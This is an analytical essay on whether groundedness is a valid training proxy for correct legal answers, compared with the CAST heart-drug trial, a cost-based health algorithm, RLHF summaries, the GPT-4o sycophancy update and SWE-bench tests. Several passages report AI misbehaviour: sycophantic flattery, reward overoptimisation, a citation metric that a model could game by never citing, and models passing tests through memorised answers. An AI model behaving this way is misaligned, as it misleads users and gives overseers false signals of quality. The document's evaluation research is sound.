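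The first version of the paper presented the scores from the smaller graph as real hallucination rates. Ovcharov explains that they seemed believable partly because they were close to the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues had found for American research tools. Even after the correction, the measure isn't useful for comparing models. With 100 questions, neither graph can reliably separate any two of the four models. The larger graph can identify some invented article numbers, but the models made too few of them for a useful comparison.

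### Relevant and current citations

Ovcharov also defines a fuller measure that distinguishes nonexistent, irrelevant and outdated provisions. For each citation, *E* is 1 if the provision appears in the graph, *R* is 1 if a court has cited it in a case similar to the question, and *T* is 1 if it was in force on the relevant date. Otherwise, each is 0. The score for the citation is

*E* × (*R* + *T*) ÷ 2

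A nonexistent provision scores 0. One that is current but irrelevant, or relevant but repealed, scores 0.5. A response's score is the average over its citations. Ovcharov has computed *E* but not *R* or *T*, so the full score is so far only a definition.

Even the full measure would miss some outdated law. It identifies a provision by its code and article number, which can stay the same when the text changes. Section 574b of the German Civil Code once required a tenant to object in writing and now allows email, but the measure would count the section as in force both before and after the change. An answer that stated the old requirement and cited that section could receive full marks.

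If a developer used either measure as a reward, the score for responses with no citations would also matter. Citation grounding is defined as 1 for these responses, so a model could get a perfect score by never citing anything. Hu and colleagues score them zero, which would reward a model for adding at least one citation it is sure of.

Ovcharov did use the graph to train a model, with training data from 2,244 Ukrainian decisions from 2024. For each decision, a program wrote two versions of a short text, one with the correct citation and the other with a false one. Ovcharov then trained Qwen2.5-3B to prefer the correct version using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs. The trained model preferred the correct version in 99.7% of new pairs.

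Most of the pairs were too easy to test much legal knowledge. About a quarter used a false article number between 9000 and 9999, higher than any article in a Ukrainian code. Another half cited an unrelated code. The "anachronism" option was supposed to introduce laws from the wrong date, but the program never checked dates. Ovcharov also didn't test whether the trained model cites the right law when it writes its own answers.

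### Rewarding support and justified refusals

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) came closer to rewarding groundedness itself in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They built LegalRewardBench, a set of preference pairs in which the better response either follows the supplied passages or declines to answer because the passages are insufficient.

The researchers used 100 questions written by legal experts about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with a reference answer and a passage that supported it. For each question, they prepared six sets of ten passages. Three sets included the supporting passage, and three left out both that passage and others on the same topic. Four language models answered each question using each of its six sets, which produced 2,400 responses.

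Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the responses. It first judged whether a response attempted an answer. If so, it judged whether the passages supported the answer, whether the answer agreed with the expert's, and whether it included the necessary conditions and exceptions. To choose the better of two responses, the researchers compared them on these points in order and stopped at the first difference. When the supporting passage was missing, they considered only whether the response declined to answer.

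This process produced 1,220 pairs, most of which depend on whether to answer at all:

| What decides the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| One response answers, and the passages are sufficient | 610 |
| One response declines, and the passages are insufficient | 347 |
| Support from the passages | 169 |
| Agreement with the expert's answer | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

Fewer than 5% of the pairs test correctness directly, and only 4 of those are among the 156 test pairs. The comparison order also ranks support above correctness, so an answer that follows an outdated passage would beat a correct answer from memory if the researchers had classed the passages as sufficient. They could class them this way because experts had already identified the right passage. A research tool that has retrieved *Reynolds* has no expert label indicating that *Dobbs* is missing.

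Passages that are on topic but insufficient to answer the question are a realistic danger. The four models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time when the passages were random, but only about 74% of the time when a search method had chosen them for their similarity to the question.

Three other language models independently labelled the responses. Rebuilding the pairs from their labels left 91.7% unchanged and reversed 1.2%. No lawyers checked the labels, although the questions and reference answers came from experts.

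### The effect of balancing length

Franzone and colleagues used language models as reward models, scoring each response by its probability. The usual score is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, which are negative, so longer responses tend to score lower. For example, if the average is −0.5 per token, an 11-token refusal scores −5.5 and a 94-token answer scores −47; these lengths were typical of the original pairs. On LegalRewardBench, the researchers therefore used the average log probability per token.

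They also rewrote many of the short responses so that length no longer revealed which was better, and trained the models with DPO. The table shows how often the models preferred the better response in 280 held-out pairs. ContextualJudgeBench is a benchmark of similar pairs that isn't specific to law.

| Training data | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 66.4% | 67.6% |
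| Original legal pairs | 63.6% | 61.9% |
| Both of these | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.1% | 81.8% |
| ContextualJudgeBench and length-balanced legal pairs | 81.4% | 84.9% |

The best result for Ministral-8B was 25.6 points above its starting point. But the rewriting changed more than the length of the responses. In pairs where the passages were sufficient, the worse response had usually been a short, unnecessary refusal. The researchers prompted an untrained copy of Ministral-8B to ignore the passages, and replaced that response with the answer it wrote from general knowledge. These pairs then tested whether a model favours supported answers over unsupported ones, instead of whether it favours answering over refusing when it should answer. Some of the unsupported answers may have been correct.

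They rewrote the test pairs in the same way, again with Ministral-8B, so some of the gain may come from learning to recognise that model's style. Testing on pairs rewritten by a different model, or by people, would show how much.

The results on ContextualJudgeBench are reassuring because its pairs came from elsewhere, although part of the benchmark was in the training data. When the passages were insufficient, the trained Ministral-8B preferred the refusal 78% of the time, up from 30%. Skywork-Reward-8B, an existing reward model, did so in only 2% of these pairs. Using it to train a legal tool would probably teach the tool to answer when it shouldn't. On completeness, the trained Ministral-8B was still no better than chance, which is a weakness in law because a missing exception can reverse an answer.

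### Better judgements or better answers

Franzone and colleagues showed that their models became better at choosing between two responses. They didn't use those choices to train another model or rerank its answers, or test the trained models' own written answers. So there is no evidence yet that the 25.6-point gain makes a legal tool more accurate, and a developer who trained a tool against one of these reward models could still run into overoptimisation.

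The nearest thing to an accuracy test was Housing Statute QA, a set of 500 yes-or-no questions about American housing law, each with the relevant statute. The model had to rank the right conclusion above its opposite, which is nearly the same as answering the question. Ministral-8B's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, although most of its legal training data came from Victoria.

Much of this gain came from correcting a bias. Before training, the model almost always chose yes, so it was right on all questions where the answer was yes and on 0.3% of the others. After training, it was right on 60.7% of the yes questions and 74.2% of the others. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because with the original mix of questions those two rates would give an overall accuracy of about 67%, not 70.4%.

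The gain was also much smaller for other models and harder questions. Two Qwen models improved by less than three points on the housing questions. On 117 bar exam questions, Ministral-8B rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error. All these tests supplied the right source, so they don't show how the models would handle an overruled case or an amended statute.

### Form, existence and support

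Of these measures, only the support label in LegalRewardBench measures groundedness in the computer-science sense. The benchmark's overall score combines that label with decisions about when to answer. Hu and colleagues also use an auxiliary reward, in which Gemini 3 Pro judges whether the cited statutes support the conclusion. This reward comes close to measuring groundedness, but the model chooses and quotes the statutes itself, so the judge may be comparing the conclusion with misquoted text.

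The other measures cover only the form or existence of citations, apart from the two parts of the graph measure that nobody has computed. To see the difference, suppose that a tool tells the German tenant that an objection by email is invalid, and quotes the old text of section 574b from a supplied document:

| Measure | What it measures | Likely result for the outdated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Citation count | Form | Reward rises |
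| Structural check, adapted to statutes | Form | Pass |
| Citation graph, as computed | Existence | Pass |
| Statute authenticity | Existence and wording | Pass if the database includes the old text, otherwise fail |
| Statutes support the conclusion | Support from the law the model cites | Full marks if the judge relies on the quoted text |
| Support label in LegalRewardBench | Groundedness | Fully supported |

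The authenticity check could catch this error without using the tenant's question, because the old wording no longer matches the current statute. But a check against the same database would wrongly reject an accurate quotation of the old text in a dispute from 2024, when that text was still the law.

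## Similar mismatches in medicine and in language models

None of the legal experiments trained a tool for groundedness alone and then had lawyers grade its answers. Cardiologists ran a comparable test in the late 1980s. They gave some patients drugs that improved a proxy and others a placebo, then counted the deaths in each group. AI companies and people who test their models have since found several other mismatches between a score and its purpose. Some of these scores were flawed from the start, and others worked until developers optimised for them too hard.

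### Heart drugs that suppressed extra beats

Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These survivors are more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a plausible explanation that doctors had: extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Drugs that suppressed the beats therefore seemed likely to save lives, but nobody knew whether they did.

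The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) was designed to find out. Its *Preliminary report* (1989) covers 2,309 patients who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried to suppress each patient's extra beats with one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) and checked the result with a portable heart monitor. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises medical studies, a drug had to suppress 80% to 90% of the arrhythmia.

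Only the 1,727 patients whose extra beats had been suppressed by a drug entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to active treatment or a placebo. If the treated patients did badly, it would therefore be hard to argue that the drugs had failed to suppress their extra beats.

After an average of ten months, the results for encainide and flecainide were:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
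|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) reports that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. Nonfatal events such as fainting and further heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for milder signs of harm would have had little warning.

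The score left out everything the drugs did to the heart besides suppressing extra beats. The investigators couldn't explain the deaths at the time. A later review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, attributes them to the scar tissue and poor blood supply that a heart attack leaves behind. Selecting drugs by their effect on extra beats gave doctors a reason to prescribe them and no way to notice this danger, though it didn't create the danger.

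*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the trial continued with moricizine and that the investigators stopped that part early as well, because mortality was higher on the drug. But the result covers only a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended it to people with other heart conditions, whom the trial had not included. Evidence that a proxy works or fails applies only under certain conditions of use.

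### Prentice's condition for a surrogate endpoint

Four months before the preliminary report on CAST, the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a surrogate, or proxy, endpoint in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Under his definition, a measure is a surrogate only if a test for a difference between treatments on that measure is also a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint. He objected to looser definitions, such as a measure that correlates well enough with the outcome of interest.

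He turned this definition into two requirements. Let *x* be the treatment, *S*(*t*) the patient's history on the surrogate up to time *t*, and λ the death rate at time *t*. Then

λ(*t*; *S*(*t*), *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*(*t*))

λ(*t*; *S*(*t*)) ≠ λ(*t*)

The first line means that patients with the same surrogate history die at the same rate whichever treatment they receive, so the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect on survival. The second line means only that the surrogate history gives some information about the risk of death.

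Extra heartbeats met the second requirement, because patients who had more of them were more likely to die, but they failed the first. If the death rate had depended only on the extra beats, and had risen with them, patients on the drugs should have had fewer deaths than those on placebo. They had far more, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way other than through the extra beats. A correlation between a proxy and the goal is evidence only for the second requirement.

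The same reasoning applies to two versions of a legal research tool. The version is the treatment, groundedness is the surrogate, and correctness is the true endpoint. The first requirement is that the share of grounded answers that are correct is the same in both versions, and likewise for ungrounded answers. In the earlier notation, *v* and *u* must each be the same before and after training, as the invented table on settled and recently changed law assumed. The second requirement is that *v* and *u* differ from each other.

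This translation has a technical limit. Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out that Prentice's two requirements are equivalent to his definition only when the endpoints are binary. That condition is met when each answer is judged grounded or not and correct or not, but not when groundedness is scored as a supported share, such as 0.80.

Whether a measure is valid can also depend on what is being compared. Prentice's example is blood pressure, which might be a surrogate for heart disease for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, groundedness might be adequate for comparing two models that read the same up-to-date collection. It would be a poor way to compare a tool that searches current law with one that searches a ten-year-old archive, since both could follow their documents equally well.

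Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often a measure would qualify. He pointed to a large prevention trial in which one group had lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the other, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear. His condition is strict enough that useful measures can fail it. He accepted that such measures may still help researchers understand what a treatment does, but they can't replace the count of deaths.

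### Predicted cost in place of medical need

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such piece of software in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Health systems applied it to about 70 million patients a year, according to slides on the study in SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*.

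The health systems wanted to find the patients who most needed care. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, which is easier to measure than need because insurers already record every payment. Sick people tend to cost more, and the software predicted costs accurately.

But patients with equal needs don't always receive equal care. In a hypothetical example, two people each have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. One lives near a hospital and sees three specialists, at a cost of $15,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and her care costs $8,000. An algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost would give her lower priority even if it predicted both amounts perfectly, although she is just as ill and may need help more.

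The United States spends less on care for Black patients than for White patients with the same needs, because access to care is unequal. As a result, Obermeyer and colleagues found, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, as signs of uncontrolled illness showed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate comes from calculating whom a corrected score would select, not from a trial in which those patients received help.

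The gap arose when developers chose to predict cost. More data or a better model wouldn't have closed it, because the model already predicted costs well. Testing the accuracy of those predictions wouldn't have revealed it either. The researchers needed a separate measure of health, which they had to compare across groups of patients.

Their comparison of the health of two racial groups with the same score resembles Prentice's first requirement, that two treatment groups with the same surrogate history have the same death rate. One could test a groundedness score in the same way, by comparing how often answers on settled law and answers on recently changed law are correct when they have the same score. If the answers on recently changed law were correct less often, the score would be overrating the answers most likely to mislead a lawyer.

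### Summaries trained on human preferences

The proxy can also come from human judgements of the goal itself. In the OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. Developers had often scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE correlates poorly with people's opinions of quality, so the researchers collected those opinions directly.

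People compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one. The published dataset has 64,832 such comparisons. A reward model then learned to give each summary a score so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

The researchers set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero. By this formula, people should prefer a summary that scored 2 to a human-written one with an average score about 88% of the time. The researchers could therefore compare the reward model's predictions with people's actual choices.

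They trained the summarising model by reinforcement learning, with the reward

reward = score − β log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the original model)

The second term is a KL penalty, which a larger β makes stronger.

The method worked well with moderate optimisation. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the improvement came from length, since the models trained with the method wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%.

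Stiennon and colleagues then varied the strength of the penalty to see how far they could optimise the score. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. With more optimisation, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and then the summaries got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

In this case, optimisation caused the mismatch. The reward model had predicted people's choices reasonably well for the summaries in its training data, but the heavily optimised model wrote summaries unlike the ones in that data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later measured the same rise and fall using a gold-standard reward model in place of people. The pattern is still familiar to developers. In course slides on training with human feedback, Lambert describes runs in which the training reward keeps climbing while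 other evaluations peak and then decline.

A second mismatch can arise before any optimisation, when the people who compare outputs don't share the researchers' goal. In earlier work on summaries, labellers preferred text copied from the source, and the researchers often disagreed with them. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73%.

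### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually indicates that something went wrong, so the signal had some value. But people sometimes give a response a thumbs-up because it agrees with them.

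OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how a shift in weights can do this. Suppose the reward is the primary score plus *w* times a score for user approval:

| Reply | Primary score | User approval | Reward at *w* = 0.5 | Reward at *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out a flaw in the user's plan | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
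| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.23 |

Training reinforces the honest reply at the lower weight and the flattering reply at the higher one. Neither score has changed, so a developer who checked each signal separately would find both working as before.

OpenAI's account is consistent with this. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the problem to a focus on short-term feedback that neglected how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. But the update also changed the model's use of memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have tipped the model into sycophancy. It didn't publish an experiment that removed them one at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs-up signal is uncertain.

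The checks before release had the same weakness. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none that counted towards the launch decision measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, those who received the new version seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as the new reward. If users approve of flattery, their approval will raise a flattering model's score in both training and the test, so the test score adds little information to the training score.

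Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback showed that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

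User feedback already tended to reward agreement, but this became a serious problem only when training gave that feedback more influence, so both deficiency and optimisation played a part. The company has since called its decision to launch a mistake and committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

### Code that passes its tests

A computer can run code and check the result, so programming might seem to avoid these difficulties. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, uses problems that users reported in twelve open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. The change is checked with tests the model never sees, and it passes if it satisfies the tests for the fix and doesn't break those for existing functions.

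A project needs changes that its maintainers, the people who look after the code, would accept. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares this standard with passing a benchmark's tests. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI had selected with the help of software engineers. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in the benchmark to review 296 changes written by five models. Most of the changes had passed the tests.

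The maintainers reviewed the changes as they normally would, except that they couldn't run automated checks and ignored whether a change came with new tests. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. It also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

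On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Around half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem at all. The last kind of failure is the most surprising, because the tests are mainly meant to detect it.

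The choice of standard also affected how the models compared. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time:

| Model | Judged by tests | Judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 on the tests but lower with the maintainers, who found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. The estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark fall within a narrow range of lengths. The order of these two models could easily be due to chance, but the large drop for every model is a firmer result.

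METR does not present this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments, as human programmers normally can. Better instructions might fix many of the problems with style. All five models now have successors, whose results could differ. But an earlier test on harder tasks found a similar mismatch. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to use.

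Tests can err in the other direction too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 benchmark problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated a rate of 5% to 10%, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

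The most common flaw was tests that required the fix to be written in a particular way. For one problem, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the description given to the model never mentioned that name, so a correct solution with a different name would fail. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the description covered only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

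METR's data seem to conflict with this, because maintainers found a valid change among those rejected for only 1 of 27 problems. But the sample was small and not random, and a maintainer may reject working code for its style. OpenAI also looked specifically at problems that models tended to fail, where bad tests should be most common.

Models can pass even the flawed tests if their training data included the answers, which it may have, because the projects' code and release notes are public. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also probed three models from different companies, and all of them could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.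 Having this information raises a model's score without improving its ability to program.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. On its 731 public problems, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and AI agents under human supervision identified 200. Some tests were too strict, while others covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete fixes could pass. Engineers judged this second flaw to be the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

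Most of the gap between passing tests and writing acceptable code was there from the start, because the tests never covered readability or a project's conventions. It is unclear whether the gap has grown as models improved. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, which is well within the margin of error.

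### How groundedness compares

| Case | Score | Goal | What the score left out | Origin of the gap | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drugs | Fewer extra beats | Survival | Other effects of the drugs | Present from the start | A randomised trial that counted deaths |
| Extra-help programmes | Predicted cost | Medical need | Needs that didn't lead to spending | Present from the start | Comparing patients' health at equal scores |
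| Summaries | Predicted preference | Summaries people prefer | Summaries unlike those already compared | Opened by optimisation | Human comparisons at several strengths of optimisation |
| GPT-4o update | Several rewards, including user approval | Honest, useful help | Users' longer-term interests | Present in the feedback, widened by training | Use after release |
| Coding tests | Tests passed | A change maintainers accept | Style, conventions and some errors | Mostly present from the start | Review by maintainers and engineers |
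| Legal answers | Groundedness | Correct law | Whether the sources state the governing rule | Present from the start, effect of training unknown | Grading by lawyers |

An outdated case can make an answer wrong without lowering its groundedness score, just as the heart drugs could kill a patient whose extra beats they had suppressed. But a supporting passage is useful to a lawyer in itself, while suppressing the extra beats had no known benefit of its own for patients without symptoms.

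The comparison with health costs is weaker because groundedness is plausibly part of a good legal answer, while cost is not part of medical need. A developer therefore has reason to keep groundedness in the criterion, whereas the health systems had reason to stop using cost as a label for need. In both cases, a good average can hide a bad result for one group, such as patients with poor access to care or questions about law that has just changed.

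For a summary, groundedness is nearly the goal. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to rate a summary's accuracy by whether its statements appeared in the Reddit post it summarized. If the post contains a factual error, a faithful summary should repeat it. A legal research tool that faithfully repeats an overruled case has failed, because the lawyer wants to know the law and the case is only evidence of it.

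The GPT-4o update shows the risk of using related measures for training and for approval. A vendor that rewarded its tool for groundedness and then released whichever version scored highest on a groundedness benchmark would repeat one of OpenAI's mistakes. User feedback might not reveal the problem either, since a lawyer may well approve of an outdated answer that helps her client. Groundedness does have the advantage of not depending on whether the user is pleased.

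Coding tests are the closest match to groundedness scores. Passing the tests is part of what maintainers want, just as support from the cited sources is part of what lawyers want. A program can check either one quickly, but the rest is left to experts. Passing tests is better evidence of a correct fix than a groundedness score is of a correct answer, because programmers wrote the tests for a known, accepted fix, while a groundedness score can be computed without a correct answer. Maintainers can also find most defects by reading the change and the project's code, whereas a lawyer who reads an answer and every source it cites may still miss the decision that overruled one of them.

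## How to test and improve a training criterion

The trial of heart drugs exposed a bad proxy because the investigators counted deaths as well as extra heartbeats. A developer can test groundedness as a proxy in a similar way, by having lawyers grade a tool's answers for correctness before and after the tool is trained for groundedness.

### A test procedure

The developer first defines the deployment criterion for a particular use. For a research tool for American lawyers, a correct answer might be one that states the rule in force in the client's jurisdiction on the date of the facts, includes any exception that would change the outcome, and contains no false statement of law. A tool that summarises contracts would need a different definition, which might consist mostly of groundedness.

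Next, the developer collects answers, computes a groundedness score for each one, and has lawyers grade the same answers for correctness. Averages from two separate sets of answers would not show how many wrong answers were well supported. The lawyers shouldn't see the scores, and they need to look beyond the retrieved documents, because the reason for an error is often not in them.

At least some answers need two graders, to check that the labels don't depend on who assigned them. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends Cohen's kappa when the same two people sort every item into categories, and the more general Krippendorff's alpha when some ratings are missing. It proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy a system. The graders in the study by Magesh and colleagues had a kappa of 0.77, slightly below that. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI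 agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance, but Caban picked the papers by hand, so the share may differ across the field.

Grading is the main expense. At 45 minutes per answer, two lawyers would need a total of 300 hours to each grade all 200 answers. If the second lawyer graded only 50 of them, the total would be about 190 hours.

The developer then counts the answers that are both grounded and correct, only grounded, only correct, or neither. These counts are kept separately for each jurisdiction, for settled and recently changed law, and for questions with false premises. Finally, the developer trains the tool and has lawyers grade its answers to questions not used in training. The earlier grades aren't enough, because training can change which errors the score misses. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect automatic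 graders, describes a medical example in which a weak judge supplied the reward. During training, the share of newly credited items that didn't deserve credit rose from 39% to 65%.

### An example with 200 answers

The following numbers are invented. Before training, lawyers grade 200 answers:

| Type of question | Grounded, correct | Grounded, incorrect | Not grounded, correct | Not grounded, incorrect | Accuracy |
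|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled law | 68 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 80% |
| Rule differs by jurisdiction | 18 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 57.5% |
| Recently changed law | 6 | 18 | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| False premise | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 45% |
| **All** | **96** | **40** | **32** | **32** | **64%** |

Groundedness looks like a weak but useful guide to correctness overall, but not in recently changed law, where the grounded answers are less often correct than the ungrounded ones. Overall, 71% of the grounded answers are correct, compared with 50% of the ungrounded ones, and the correlation between groundedness and correctness is 0.20. In recently changed law, only 6 of the 24 grounded answers are correct, compared with 10 of the 16 ungrounded ones, and the correlation is −0.38.

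The developer now trains the tool for groundedness, and it answers the same questions again:

| Type of question | Grounded, correct | Grounded, incorrect | Not grounded, correct | Not grounded, incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled law | 92 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 94% |
| Rule differs by jurisdiction | 23 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Recently changed law | 8 | 29 | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| False premise | 4 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
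| **All** | **127** | **61** | **6** | **6** | **66.5%** |

Average groundedness has risen from 68% to 94%, and average accuracy from 64% to 66.5%. But the tool has become much worse on questions about recently changed law and questions that rest on false premises. It now makes 67 errors, down from 72, but 61 of them have a supporting source, up from 40, and a lawyer is least likely to notice errors of that kind.

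The first table would also have led the developer to overestimate overall accuracy. If grounded and ungrounded answers had stayed 71% and 50% accurate, overall accuracy would have reached 69%. It was lower because the accuracy of grounded answers dropped to 68%, which violates Prentice's condition.

Forty questions on changed law are too few to be sure that the answers got worse. If seven answers got worse and one got better, for example, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time. A developer who cares about changed law should make these questions a larger share of the test than they are of real use, and weight each group of questions by its share of real use when calculating the overall average.

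Comparing the two versions question by question also shows losses that an average hides. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small example from a 100-item test of recognising users' intent. The new model got 79 items right and the old one 75, but the new model failed three that the old one had got right.

### How well benchmarks are validated

Psychologists ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what its users take it to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Most of the papers define what they measure, but far fewer check their measurements:

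| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

A groundedness benchmark can have a clear definition and still be a poor guide to legal accuracy. The important check is a comparison with a more realistic setting, which fewer than a third of the papers include. Bean and colleagues also warn against reusing questions just because they are easy to obtain. For instance, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bar exam questions probably have a similar weakness as a test of legal research, because examiners have little reason to ask about a rule that changed last month.

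When two reviewers coded the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale corrected for chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which were used in the main analysis. Two benchmarks should rank the models similarly if they measure the same thing (convergent validity) and less similarly if they measure different things (discriminant validity).

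Many benchmarks failed one of these tests. Safety benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias, often ranked models quite differently, but reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they agreed with each other. One widely reported measure of bias, BBQ accuracy, had more in common with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't provide enough information to tell. A model could choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

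Safety benchmarks can agree weakly without being bad, since a word like "bias" covers several different things. Strong agreement can also mislead, because a generally better model tends to do well on everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows that a supposed common ability behind benchmark scores can largely reflect model size. If larger legal models are both more grounded and more accurate, that is little evidence of how training one of them for groundedness would affect its accuracy.

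Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring format predicted similarity between benchmarks about twice as strongly as the stated subject did. Benchmarks judged by a language model tended to resemble one another. If one language model judged both groundedness and correctness, a correlation between the two scores might therefore come partly from the judge, which is a good reason to have lawyers assign the correctness labels.

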